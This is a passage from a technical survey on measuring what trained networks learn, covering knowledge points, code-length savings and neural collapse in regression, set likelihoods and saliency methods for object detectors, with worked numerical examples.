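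A fixed list of $K$ classes has a mathematical advantage, because $\log_2 K$ bits per label is both an upper limit for mutual information and a starting point for code length. This may help explain why researchers tested methods based on mutual information and code length on classifiers, but it can't explain why they tested knowledge points on classifiers too, since knowledge points don't use the entropy of the label.

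The design of the networks may also have favored image classification. The 2020 paper measured visual concepts only in fully connected layers, where each value depends on every value in the previous layer. Among image classifiers, VGG networks end with three of these layers, but ResNets usually have one. The researchers therefore replaced that layer with two convolutional and three fully connected layers so that they could make the same measurements.

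Zhang and colleagues later included the last convolutional layer, where the Tiny-ImageNet results were less clear. The student had more foreground points than the baseline in five of six comparisons, but it also had more background points in five. Its $\lambda$ was higher in four and lower in two. For VGG-19, the student had fewer foreground points (15.91 against 16.78) and a lower $\lambda$ (0.61 against 0.64). Many detection and segmentation networks consist mainly of convolutional layers, so these weaker results are probably a better guide than those for fully connected layers to what the method would find in such networks.

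Attempts to measure the knowledge in trained networks stayed with classifiers, even though there was demand for such measurements in other tasks. Engineers were already using distillation to transfer knowledge between networks for object detection and segmentation. The papers that Zhang and colleagues cite for this work date from 2018 and 2019, before the first count of visual concepts in distilled networks.

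### A later test of the pattern

More recent work on distillation has the same limit. In *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues object that counting visual concepts is hard to apply widely because people must annotate foreground and background. Their alternative, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2025, needs no such annotation, but it depends on class labels in two places.

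The method compares a student with a network of the same design that was trained without a teacher. It removes what their features have in common and uses the remainder to draw a heat map of the image. Drawing the map is the first step that needs a class label, because the method calculates how strongly the score for a particular class responds to each part of the remaining features. The method then keeps the highlighted pixels, blurs the others and feeds the altered image back into the network.

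The second label appears in the relevance score, which measures how closely the resulting features match the correct answers. Adhane and colleagues turn each class name into a vector with BERT and calculate the distance correlation between these vectors and the features. This correlation is zero if the two are independent and high if images with very different features also tend to have very different labels. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the BERT vectors can place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "truck", which a plain list of classes would not do.

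This refinement makes no difference for the other main dataset, which contains only cats and dogs. Two labels have only one distance between them, and multiplying all the distances by the same number does not change distance correlation. Any two different vectors would therefore give the same score as BERT's.

Adhane and colleagues tested three kinds of distillation on four layers of ResNet-50, using two datasets. The student had a higher relevance score than the network trained without a teacher in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the third layer on CIFAR-10 with a method that transfers attention patterns, where the student scored 0.0256 and the other network scored 0.0282. All the scores were below 0.1 on a scale that runs to 1, so the ranking is more informative than the values.

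The score also detected a case in which distillation failed. A small ResNet-18 that learned directly from a much larger ResNet-101 had a relevance score of 0.0052 on the last layer, compared with 0.0063 for a ResNet-18 without a teacher. With a medium-sized ResNet-50 as an intermediate teacher, the score rose to 0.0082. The metric could therefore help engineers choose a suitable teacher.

All these experiments, and another on diseased plants, used image classification. Adhane and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to extend the method to other tasks. The distance correlation needs only a way to measure how far apart two targets are, so it does not require classes. The heat map would need a larger change, because someone would have to choose a replacement for the class score.

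One paper can't show that the pattern holds for all recent work, and the 2026 research on epiplexity is a counterexample because it did not depend on class labels. However, that research concerns the structure in a dataset, not the task knowledge in a trained detector or translator.

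## Regression: numeric targets have no natural unit of knowledge

Like a classifier, a network that predicts a person's age or the price of a house gives one output for each input. But a classifier has a limited number of possible answers, and most of the metrics described so far depend on that limit.

### Entropy without a ceiling

Unlike a class label, a numeric target doesn't limit how much information a network can have about it. Suppose ages are spread evenly between 0 and 100. In whole years, there are 100 possible answers and the entropy is 6.6 bits. In months it is 10.2 bits, and in days 15.2. Halving the rounding step always adds one bit of entropy.

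Differential entropy avoids the infinite result by leaving the rounding step out. For a target with probability density $p(y)$, it is

$$h(y) = -\int p(y)\log_2 p(y)\,dy$$

The differential entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\log_2\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e)$, or about $\log_2\sigma + 2.05$ bits. Normally distributed distances with a standard deviation of 10 metres have a differential entropy of 5.37 bits. The same distances have 12.01 bits in centimetres and −4.60 bits in kilometres. Multiplying a target by $c$ adds $\log_2 c$, so the value alone does not measure how much there is to know.

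Numeric outputs also make it unclear when two predictions are the same. A classifier that is fairly sure of "sparrow" still chooses "sparrow" after a small change in its features. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, point out that regression has no natural margin of this kind. In their tests, six types of network estimated age from photographs of faces with typical errors of about 9 years. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, in the direction that increased the error, raised the typical errors to between 10.8 and 12.2 years. Almost any shift in a feature can change a numeric output a little, but 40.1 years is hardly a different answer from 40.0, so whoever compares the predictions has to state a tolerance within which they count as the same.

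### Differences in code length

Code lengths solve the problem of units if they are used only to compare two models. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to round every distance to a small step $\Delta$. A model with density $p(y|x)$ gives the rounded value a probability of about $p(y|x)\Delta$, so the code length is

$$-\log_2 p(y|x) - \log_2\Delta$$

The second term is the same for both models and disappears when one code length is subtracted from the other.

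Suppose a reference model that always predicts the average distance has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres. After training, a network reduces this to 2.5 metres. The saving per example is

$$\log_2\frac{10}{2.5} = \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

In centimetres the two values are 1,000 and 250, and the saving is still 2 bits. Yu and colleagues approximate the mutual information between a target and a feature with an equivalent formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(\text{var}(y)/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error. In metres, the variance is 100 and the MSE is 6.25, which again gives 2 bits.

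The saving depends on the reference model. If the reference code is built for a standard deviation of 100 metres when the true value is 10, each distance takes about 2.6 bits more to send, and the trained network appears to save 4.6 bits instead of 2. The uniform code used for classes can't cover all real numbers, but a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the targets is a reasonable replacement.

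There is still no natural upper limit. Reducing the error from 2.5 metres to about 16 centimetres saves another 4 bits, whether or not anyone needs that precision. Random measurement error can set a limit, but some targets have no random error. If each recorded distance has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, no model can do better than that on new examples, and the saving in this Gaussian example cannot exceed about 4.3 bits.

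### The wrong noise model

A network trained with squared error usually outputs a single number, not a probability distribution. To calculate a code length, researchers have to add a noise model, which specifies how likely errors of different sizes are. Yu and colleagues explain that minimising squared error corresponds to assuming Gaussian errors, and minimising absolute error corresponds to assuming Laplacian errors, where large values are more likely.

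The saving depends heavily on the noise model's standard deviation. In the example above, the saving is 2 bits when the standard deviation is set to the correct value of 2.5 metres. With the same predictions, the saving falls to 1.5 bits if it is set to 5 metres, and becomes a loss of about 0.5 bits if it is set to 1 metre.

The shape of the distribution matters most for rare, large errors. At a resolution of 1 metre, encoding an error of 50 metres takes about 291 bits with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 2.5 metres, but about 43 bits with a Laplacian of the same standard deviation. Under the Gaussian model, one such error cancels the savings on more than 100 ordinary examples. A low total could therefore mean that the network has learned little or that the researchers chose an unsuitable noise model.

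Yu and colleagues try to avoid this choice. They work with information-bottleneck training. For an input $x$ and a feature $t$, the usual version combines squared error with an upper bound on $I(x;t)$. They replace both parts with measures based on the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, which for two densities $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{CS}(p;q) = -\log\frac{\left(\int p(x)q(x)\,dx\right)^2}{\int p(x)^2dx\int q(x)^2dx}$$

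It is zero when the densities are equal. Researchers can estimate it from examples by comparing every pair with a kernel, a function that gives a high value to similar numbers and a low value to distant ones. They don't need to assume that the errors are Gaussian or Laplacian. But the kernel has a width, and a width of 10 means something different in metres than in centimetres. Researchers therefore have to standardise the target or adjust the width to the unit.

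The experiments covered four tables of data (house prices, energy use, air pollution and bicycle hire), rotated digits and ages of faces. Without any compression, the new method had a lower root-mean-square error than ordinary squared-error training on all six datasets. The error fell from 8.870 to 8.702 years for ages and from 4.351 to 4.165 degrees for rotation angles. Under the Gaussian formula, all the gains are small. They equal 0.03 bits per example for ages, 0.06 for rotation angles and about 0.18 for air pollution, which had the largest gain.

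Yu and colleagues also compared the methods after removing half of the information about the input. Their method had the lowest error on all six datasets, and on house prices, rotation angles and ages its error was lower than without compression. However, they measured $I(x;t)$ with each method's own estimator, so "half" may not be the same amount for all of them. They calculated $I(y;t)$ for their charts with the Gaussian formula, although they designed their training method to avoid the Gaussian assumption.

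### Accurate predictions with the wrong slopes

Saved bits measure how well a network predicts a number, not whether it has learned how that number depends on the inputs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested whether a network had learned this dependence using the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic process. Because the equations are known, they could calculate how strongly each input should affect each output and compare that with its effect in the trained network.

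Their network had three hidden layers and predicted the state of the system a quarter of a time unit ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data ($R^2 = 0.9999$). The Gaussian formula can also be written as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$, which gives about 6.6 bits per output variable. The starting state fully determines the later one, so only arithmetic precision would limit the count for a perfect network.

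Higgs and colleagues found that the network's responses to its inputs can differ most from the equations where its forecasts are best. To see how this is possible, suppose a network's output is wrong by $0.01\sin(100x)$. Its error is never above 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by as much as 1. Training on squared error corrects the values but does little to correct such a slope. Their experiment uses a very small system, and weather models may behave differently, but it is good evidence that a high saving in bits doesn't guarantee a correct account of the relationship.

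### A tolerance for knowledge points

The knowledge-point method might help here because it examines how inputs affect a network. For a numeric output, the limit on how much the added noise can change the feature should depend on a stated tolerance $\epsilon$, such as 2 years for an age. The version below is a sketch based on the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues, who tested only classifiers.

Their limit on how far the prediction can move with the feature is a Lipschitz condition:

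$$|y' - y^*| \le \kappa\,\lVert f(x') - f^*\rVert$$

Here $y^*$ and $f^*$ are the original prediction and feature, and $y'$ and $f(x')$ are the ones for the noisy input. The Lipschitz constant $\kappa$ is the largest change in the prediction per unit of change in the feature. If the squared distance between the features is at most $\tau$, the distance itself is at most $\sqrt{\tau}$, and the prediction can change by at most $\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$. Zhang and colleagues give the limit as $\kappa\tau$, which appears to be a slip. Setting $\kappa\sqrt{\tau} = \epsilon$ gives

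$$\tau = \left(\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}\right)^2$$

If $\kappa$ is 4 years per unit of feature distance and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 2 years, then $\tau$ is 0.25. The formula with $\kappa\tau$ would give 0.5, which would allow the prediction to move by 2.8 years. If the network predicts months instead, $\kappa$ is 48 and $\epsilon$ is 24, so $\tau$ is still 0.25.

To find the noise sizes, researchers would adjust the weight $\alpha$ in the original loss until the average squared change in the feature equals $\tau$. Gaussian noise is occasionally very large, so the limit holds only on average. The root-mean-square change in the prediction is then at most $\epsilon$, if $\kappa$ is valid for all the noisy features. Researchers would calculate $\kappa$ within the range that $\tau$ allows, so they may need to adjust the two values several times.

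The limit can also be far too strict, because $\kappa$ describes the worst direction in which the feature can move. If the last hidden layer has 256 values and the output is a weighted sum of them, a change in a random direction typically moves the prediction by only 1/16 of the maximum. With a tolerance of 2 years, the prediction would typically move by about 0.13 years. Applying the tolerance directly to the output would avoid this problem, but the result would describe the whole network rather than one layer.

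For a linear model with $n$ inputs, $y = a \cdot x$, applying the tolerance to the output has an exact solution:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n}\,|a_i|}$$

Suppose a house price rises by 2,000 euros per square metre of floor area and falls by 500 euros per year of the building's age. With a tolerance of 10,000 euros, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5 square metres for the area and 14 years for the age, and doubling the tolerance doubles both standard deviations.

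If some inputs formed a background, doubling the tolerance would raise the entropy of background and other inputs by the same amount, so the number of knowledge points in this linear model would not change. Without a background, the entropies must be compared with a different baseline, and the tolerance then directly affects the count.

### Inputs without a background

A table of houses has no background because somebody chose each column for its possible relevance to the price. A column such as the age of the roof may also matter for some houses and not for others. We can't sensibly average the entropies of different columns, since area and age have different units. Changing the area from square metres to square feet adds about 2.4 nats to its entropy without changing the model.

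The column's own standard deviation $s_i$ could replace the background. An input would be a knowledge point if the noise permitted on it is clearly smaller than its normal variation, that is, if $\ln(s_i/\sigma_i) > b$. Suppose floor area has a standard deviation of 30 square metres, age has one of 10 years, and $b$ is 0.2. With a tolerance of 10,000 euros, only the area is a knowledge point. With 5,000 euros, the permitted noise on the age falls to 7 years, and both are knowledge points. Because the count depends on the tolerance, researchers would have to report it for several tolerances.

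Even with this baseline, adding noise to each input independently can produce impossible combinations, such as a house of 20 square metres with six rooms. Higgs and colleagues list two related problems among the main difficulties in explaining regression models: correlated inputs and inputs unlike any real data. A low tolerance for noise might reflect how the network treats impossible houses rather than what it has learned about real ones.

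Work on explaining predictions from tables usually starts from a reference input instead of a background. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) applied integrated gradients to predictions of bicycle hire, house prices and wine quality. This method follows a straight line from the reference to the input and adds up the effect of each column along it. The reference was the average of the training data. The average is a sensible starting point for an explanation, but the knowledge-point baseline requires identifying irrelevant columns, and the average does not identify any.

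A depth-estimation network predicts the distance to the camera for every pixel of a photograph, so the wall behind a chair is as much a part of the correct output as the chair. Treating the wall as irrelevant would remove part of the task. The floor between the chair and the wall may also help the network estimate both distances.

### Choosing a reference value

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that an explanation of a numeric prediction should use the prediction's unit and state the reference value it is compared with. A classifier has a natural reference in the boundary between two classes, but a numeric prediction has no such boundary. Asking why a model predicts a house price of 300,000 euros rather than zero is different from asking why it predicts 300,000 rather than 280,000.

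They illustrate this with an auction in which one person offers 1,100 and another 900, and the higher offer sets the price. Shapley values average a participant's effect over all the orders in which participants could join. Measured from a price of zero, they credit the first bidder with 650 and the second with 450. If the seller would not accept less than 1,000, only the 100 above that minimum needs explaining, and Shapley values credit all of it to the first bidder and nothing to the second.

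The choice of reference also affects interaction counts. With a reference of zero, the two bidders have individual effects of 1,100 and 900 and an interaction of −900. If $v$ is instead the amount by which the price exceeds 1,000, and zero for lower prices, only the first bidder's effect remains, and it is 100. The number of effects falls from three to one, although the auction and the offers are the same. Subtracting 1,000 from every price, without setting negative values to zero, would leave all three effects unchanged, because it changes only the effect of the empty set.

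Letzgus and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a prediction among the neurons of each layer in turn, back to the inputs, in two ways. One retrains the network to predict the difference from the reference value. The other, called restructuring, rewrites the last layers without changing the network's function. They compared both with Shapley values on five small datasets with 4 to 13 inputs. Restructuring had more than 22% less error than simply scaling the original explanation, and retraining had 17% less.

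In photographs of faces, the areas that seemed important depended on the reference age. For a 96-year-old, the whole face contributed to the difference from a reference age of 10, but mainly the area around the eyes contributed when the reference was 80. For a baby, the hat or hairline became more important as the reference age increased, perhaps because the network confused the hat with white hair. A count of important areas would therefore vary with the reference age, even for the same photograph and network.

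Retraining a network to get a clearer explanation can change what the network learns, as an experiment with molecules shows. Letzgus and colleagues used two versions of a network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms. With a reference of zero, the explanation assigned most of the energy to individual atoms. With a reference based on the average energy per atom, the bonds stood out more clearly, as chemists would expect. The two versions had almost the same average error on the original task (0.017 and 0.015), but when the researchers stretched one bond in a molecule, the versions predicted different energy changes of 1.45 and 2.46 electronvolts.

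### When features collapse

Studies of feature collapse examine the geometry of the features, so they need no background or reference value. In a classifier, the last-layer features of all the images in a class often move close to a single point towards the end of training. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that when the target consists of $n$ numbers, the features instead move close to a flat space with $n$ dimensions. For a single number, such as an age, that space is a line.

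They measure this by scaling each feature vector to length 1, which gives $\tilde{h}_i$, and calculating how much of it lies outside the $n$ directions in which the features vary most:

$$\text{NRC1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert\tilde{h}_i - \text{proj}(\tilde{h}_i)\rVert^2$$

A value of 0.02 means that 2% of the squared length lies outside this space on average, and zero means complete collapse. Collapse occurred on six datasets, covering robot movements, simulated driving and ages of faces. Collapse did not occur without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but a small penalty was enough to produce it.

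Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in layers below the last one. One of their datasets has four measurements of how long a graphics processor takes to multiply two matrices. The four times are nearly proportional to each other, so the target effectively has one dimension, and the collapsed features also had one. In an artificial dataset with ten target values but two true dimensions, the features had two dimensions. Rangamani and Unal take this as a sign that the networks learn general structure instead of memorising, and they report small differences between training and test errors.

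Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* that collapsed networks had higher test errors on five robot tasks. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the features vary, counted along the surface if the features lie on a curved one. They estimated it from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, while in ten dimensions it is only about 7% farther.

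The features of collapsed networks usually had a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets. For a simulated running robot with six target values, the intrinsic dimension was 5.27 for the targets and 3.6 for the features of one collapsed network. Such features have too few dimensions to reproduce all the independent variation in the targets. The features of networks that had not collapsed usually had at least as many dimensions as the targets, and reducing their dimension helped only when data were scarce or noisy.

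The two results can be reconciled because a small difference between training and test errors doesn't mean that either error is low. Rangamani and Unal themselves found that too much weight decay produced collapsed features and worse predictions. Both studies suggest comparing the features with the true dimension of the targets, not with the number of target values.

Dimension is still a poor measure of a network's knowledge. Two networks that estimate age with typical errors of 3 and 9 years may each have features that lie on a line. Collapse can't rule out memorisation either. Andriopoulos and colleagues explain collapse with a model in which training can place the features anywhere, regardless of the inputs. Their reasoning therefore also predicts collapse on the training set for a network that has memorised random numbers.

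## Object detection: several objects, unordered outputs and informative backgrounds

The difficulties of classification and regression apply to every box that a detector outputs. Detection adds new difficulties because the boxes share an image and the detector must also output the right number of them.

### From an image to a set of boxes

Detectors usually produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes each candidate as a vector containing the coordinates of two opposite corners, a probability for each class and, in some detectors, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object). The detector discards candidates with low scores. Where several remaining boxes overlap strongly, it keeps only the highest-scoring one, a step called non-maximum suppression.

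The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) sorts detectors into three families. Proposal-based detectors such as Faster R-CNN select promising regions and then classify them. Grid-based detectors such as YOLO predict bounding boxes directly. Query-based detectors such as DETR learn to output one prediction per object, so they don't need non-maximum suppression.

Training also requires a rule for pairing predictions with true objects. *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (Hess, Petersson and Svensson, 2022) describes the rule used in DETR, which makes 100 predictions per image. If the image has five objects, DETR adds 95 "no object" entries to the targets and finds the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost. A pair's cost is lower if the prediction gives the correct class a high probability and its box is close to the true one.

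### One object's foreground is another's background

Knowledge points need a background that is irrelevant to the task, but in a photograph with several objects, the background of each object includes all the others.

Suppose a photograph of a cyclist is divided into a 16 by 16 grid, where the person covers 40 cells, the bicycle 30 and the street 186. The detector uses both objects equally, so their cells have an entropy of 1, and the street cells have an entropy of 2. With the person as the foreground, the average background entropy is 1.86. All 40 person cells are knowledge points, but so are the 30 bicycle cells, which count as background. The foreground ratio $\lambda$ is therefore 40/70, or 0.57. With the bicycle as the foreground, it is 0.43. Neither ratio is close to 1, although the detector uses the two objects it has to find and ignores the street.

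In a crowd, the count can fall to zero. If one person covers 20 cells, other people cover 200 and the street covers 36, the average background entropy for that person is 1.15. The person's cells still have an entropy of 1, but the difference of 0.15 is now below the usual threshold of 0.2, so none of them count.

Researchers could avoid both problems by calculating the baseline only from cells outside every annotated object and leaving the other objects out of $\lambda$. In the crowd, the baseline would then be 2, and all 20 cells would count.

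But the area outside the annotated objects can also help a detector. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors used ski poles to detect skis, and the tap to detect a sink. The tap was not part of the annotated sink, so a detector that used it would have a lower background average and more background points. Taps tend to be above sinks, so this use of context is arguably part of what the detector has learned.

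Another problem is that a feature map covering the whole image can mix information about several objects. If noise on the cyclist's legs changes the feature, the detector may be using the legs to find the person, the bicycle or both. The 70 points in the first example show which cells affect the feature, but not which object they help to detect. Petsiuk and colleagues met a similar problem when they applied Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps from a layer's features, to a YOLO detector. Each feature map contained information about several detections, so the heat map highlighted all objects of similar categories instead of just the chosen one.

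Faster R-CNN offers a partial solution because it extracts separate features for each proposed region. Researchers could measure how noise affects one region's features and obtain a set of entropies for each object. They would need one optimisation per object instead of one per image, and they would still have to choose a baseline.

### A grid too coarse for small objects

Zhang and colleagues divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid to make the calculation faster and more stable. That works for an image cropped around one bird, but detectors usually have to find much smaller objects in a larger image. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) used images of 640 by 640 pixels for the detector EfficientDet D1. With a 16 by 16 grid, each cell of such an image would be 40 by 40 pixels.

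An object of 32 by 32 pixels has 0.64 times the area of one of these cells, compared with about 114 times for an object in the ILSVRC crops. At a random position, it fits inside a single cell about 5% of the time and lies across four cells about 60% of the time. If it is centred on the point where four cells meet, it fills 16% of each. A rule that counts a cell as foreground when the object fills at least half of it would give an object in that position no foreground cells and therefore no knowledge points.

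With cells of 8 by 8 pixels, the object would cover 16 cells, but the image would have 6,400 cells instead of 256, so the optimisation would have to find 25 times as many noise sizes. The total count would also rise, as it did for the bird photographs when Zhang and colleagues used finer grids. Cropping the image around the object would avoid the extra computation but would leave out the search for the object, as the ILSVRC tests did.

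### Class and position need separate accounts

A classifier can recognise a cat from its face and discard the information about where its tail ends, but a detector needs that information to place the edge of the box. One entropy per cell can't show whether the detector uses the cell to identify the cat, to locate it, or both.

An experiment by Petsiuk and colleagues shows that the same part of an image can affect class and position differently. They added a coloured dot to an upper corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign and trained a YOLO detector on these images. When they moved the dot inside a hydrant's box, the detector predicted a narrower box. When the dot was well away from the hydrant, the detector could find a hydrant in the background or mistake the real one for a bottle. On ordinary images without dots, average precision (the usual accuracy score for detectors)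 was about 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs than with normal training, in relative terms. A knowledge point on the dot would count as foreground, even though the dot is not part of a hydrant.

*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) found that LIME and RISE, two widely used methods for explaining classifiers, can be adapted to detectors, but they mainly explain an object's class and cannot account for its position.

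Knowledge points could use separate tolerances for the class probability and the box. The box tolerance should depend on the object's size, because a sideways shift of 10 pixels reduces the IoU between the true and predicted boxes to 0.82 for an object 100 pixels wide, but to 0.52 for one 32 pixels wide. An image with seven objects would require 14 optimisations, two for each object.

### A probability for a set of objects

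Code length requires a probability for the complete set of objects, but not a background. DETR's training loss can't be converted into bits because it doesn't provide that probability. The loss gives "no object" entries only a tenth of their normal weight, and it includes a penalty for poor overlap that, as Hess and colleagues point out, has no counterpart in their likelihood.

The order of the objects must not affect the result either. If Alice sends five boxes as a list, there are 120 possible orders, and specifying one takes $\log_2 120 = 6.9$ bits. These bits don't describe the image, and they cancel out when comparing two models that assign every order the same probability. But a model that outputs boxes one at a time might learn that annotators usually start with the largest object. It could then save up to 6.9 bits without being any better at detection.

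Hess and colleagues solve this by calculating the probability of the set itself. Each prediction $k$ has a probability $r_k$ that its object exists and a distribution $p_k(y)$ over the object's class and box. For $n$ true objects, the likelihood is

$$f(\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}) = \sum_{\pi}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_{\pi(i)}\,p_{\pi(i)}(y_i)\prod_{k\ \text{unmatched}}(1-r_k)\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the ways to match each object with a different prediction. Changing the order of the objects only changes the order of the terms.

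Suppose an image has two objects and the detector makes two predictions, with $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_2 = 0.8$. After rounding the boxes, the first prediction assigns probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01 to the two objects, and the second assigns 0.02 and 0.1. Matching the first prediction to the first object and the second to the second contributes $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.0144$, and the reverse matching contributes 0.000144. Their sum gives a code length of $-\log_2 0.014544$, or 6.1 bits. An extra prediction with $r = 0.3$ that matches neither object would multiply the likelihood by 0.7 and add about 0.5 bits.

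If an image contained three objects and the model made only two predictions, the likelihood would be zero and the code length infinite. Hess and colleagues therefore add a Poisson process, a random model that allows any number of missed objects. They build it from the predictions whose existence probability is below 0.1, so it contains some information about where missed objects are likely to be.

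The exact sum is impractical for a typical image, because seven objects and 100 predictions have about 81 trillion possible matchings. Hess and colleagues use only the 25 most likely matchings and found that including more made little difference.

### Results of the set likelihood

Hess and colleagues tested three detectors on the MSCOCO images. Other researchers had previously extended these detectors to estimate the uncertainty of their boxes. The table compares versions trained on an earlier loss, the energy score, with versions that Hess and colleagues trained further on the set likelihood. Lower values are better, except for average precision.

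| Detector and training loss | Negative log-likelihood | Boxes | Classes | False detections | Missed objects | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, energy score | 120.33 | 82.3 | 3.79 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 0.407 |
| DETR, set likelihood | 124.20 | 93.3 | 3.26 | 3.1 | 25.0 | 0.389 |
| RetinaNet, energy score | 127.66 | 103.1 | 7.95 | 10.1 | 7.2 | 0.362 |
| RetinaNet, set likelihood | 121.02 | 79.9 | 4.00 | 2.6 | 35.1 | 0.361 |
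| Faster R-CNN, energy score | 140.53 | 105.5 | 8.23 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 0.373 |
| Faster R-CNN, set likelihood | 117.77 | 62.0 | 4.94 | 3.3 | 48.1 | 0.326 |

The four parts add up to slightly more than the total because they use only the most likely matching. The boxes account for more than half of the total in every row. This share depends on the coordinate unit, but, as in regression, a difference between two detectors on the same images does not.

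Training on the set likelihood reduced the loss from false detections in all three detectors, while the loss from missed objects rose. DETR's total loss was higher than with the energy score. The new versions were also trained for 135,000 more steps, which may explain part of the improvement in the other two detectors.

Faster R-CNN has both the best likelihood and the lowest average precision after this training. Judging from the figures, it left about 2.3 objects per image to the Poisson process, compared with 0.4 before. Hess and colleagues explain that the process described these missed objects fairly well. A vague prediction that a cup is probably somewhere on the table can therefore shorten the code length, even if the detector doesn't place a confident box around the cup. This seems reasonable for a measure of knowledge, but less useful to someone who needs the box. The comparison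 with the earlier version of Faster R-CNN is imperfect, because Hess and colleagues had to exclude some of that version's detections, which had an infinite code length.

The likelihood also assumes that the predictions are independent, so it can't represent that an unclear shape is either one long sofa or two armchairs. It requires a distribution for each box, and the choice of this noise model matters, as it does in regression. Hess and colleagues obtained considerably better values with a Laplacian than with a Gaussian.

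The likelihood was designed to evaluate uncertainty, and using it to measure knowledge would require a reference model. A reasonable choice would be a Poisson process that ignores the image and models only the usual number, classes and positions of objects. The metric would be the number of bits the trained detector saves compared with this process.

Reporting the savings for boxes and classes separately would be better. Suppose a simpler reference assigns equal probability to every box in a 640 by 640 pixel image and to each of 80 classes. At a resolution of one pixel, encoding each object takes about 35 bits for its box and 6.3 bits for its class. If the trained detector predicts each coordinate with a Laplacian scale of 4 pixels, the box takes about 18 bits. The detector then saves about 17 bits on the box but can save at most 6.3 bits on the class, so a single total would mainly reflect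 localisation.

### Concepts inside detectors

Code length can't show which concepts a detector uses. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) looked for body parts in the features of three networks, including Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines objects. The method is based on Net2Vec, which trains a small linear model to predict from a layer's features which pixels belong to a concept, such as an eye. Unlike Network Dissection, Net2Vec combines many filters, and the linear model's weights form a vector that represents the concept.

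Schwalbe found that the representation of body parts was mostly independent of the size of the person in the image. This is useful to know about a detector because the same pedestrian covers far more pixels at 5 metres than at 50. But the finding concerns how the network represents body parts, not how much it has learned about pedestrians overall.

The concept labels are approximate because Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid generated them from annotated points on the body, using circles and lines with a width of 5% of the person's height. For a person 64 pixels tall, the lines are about 3 pixels wide. They included only images that contained the concept, so the scores don't measure how often the linear model would find an eye in a picture without people.

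Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), describes how to check a detector against rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If the linear model finds an eye where the detector reports no person, the rule is broken, and the detector may have missed someone. Schwalbe reports that such checks could uncover a substantial number of errors while the detector was running. The checks connect a concept to a particular place in the image, which a count for the whole layer would not do. But they need a list of concepts and rules, and, as with any probe, the detector may not use what the linear model finds.

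### Explaining individual detections

D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, explains one detection at a time. It hides random parts of the image, usually with 5,000 different masks. It runs the detector on each masked version and finds the candidate box most similar to the original detection. The similarity is the product of the IoU of the boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities and the candidate's objectness score. D-RISE then adds up the masks, weighted by these similarities, to make a saliency map, a heat map of the areas that most affect the detection. Areas that tend to be visible when the similarity is high get high values.

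The map is specific to one object, which solves the problem of the shared feature map. For 97% of the detections, the map's highest value was inside the object's box, compared with 52% for Grad-CAM. However, this test favours maps that highlight the object itself, even though a correct map should highlight the tap if the detector relies on it.

D-RISE also works on objects that the detector missed. In one photograph, the detector did not report a backpack, but the map for the backpack's true box highlighted the straps. The detector had apparently learned something about backpacks that its final output didn't show.

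In a separate test, 32 people compared maps from a more accurate and a less accurate version of YOLO for 242 objects that both had detected correctly. They preferred the map from the more accurate version in 50.2% of the responses and the other map in 27.4%. The maps therefore seem to contain some information about a detector's quality beyond its correct answers, although people's preferences measure it only indirectly.

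A saliency map shows where the evidence for one detection is, but it does not measure knowledge, because its values have no unit or zero point and so cannot be added up. Averaging the similarity over all the masks would give a single number, but a high average could mean that the detector recognises a hydrant from many different parts, or that it reports a hydrant in that place almost regardless of the image.

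Recent papers examine individual objects in other ways. *EIVE* (2026) is about explaining single detections by detection transformers, the family that includes DETR. *Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) calculates concept values for the whole image and for a crop of each proposed object. Because the number of objects varies, the method fills unused places with zeros. It keeps the concepts of different objects separate, but it builds a new model around them instead of measuring what an existing detector has learned.

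Sparse autoencoders could provide concepts without people having to list them. They convert a layer's features into a much longer vector in which most values are zero and each remaining value ideally stands for one pattern. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied them to image patches in vision transformers, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to a network that classifies aircraft.

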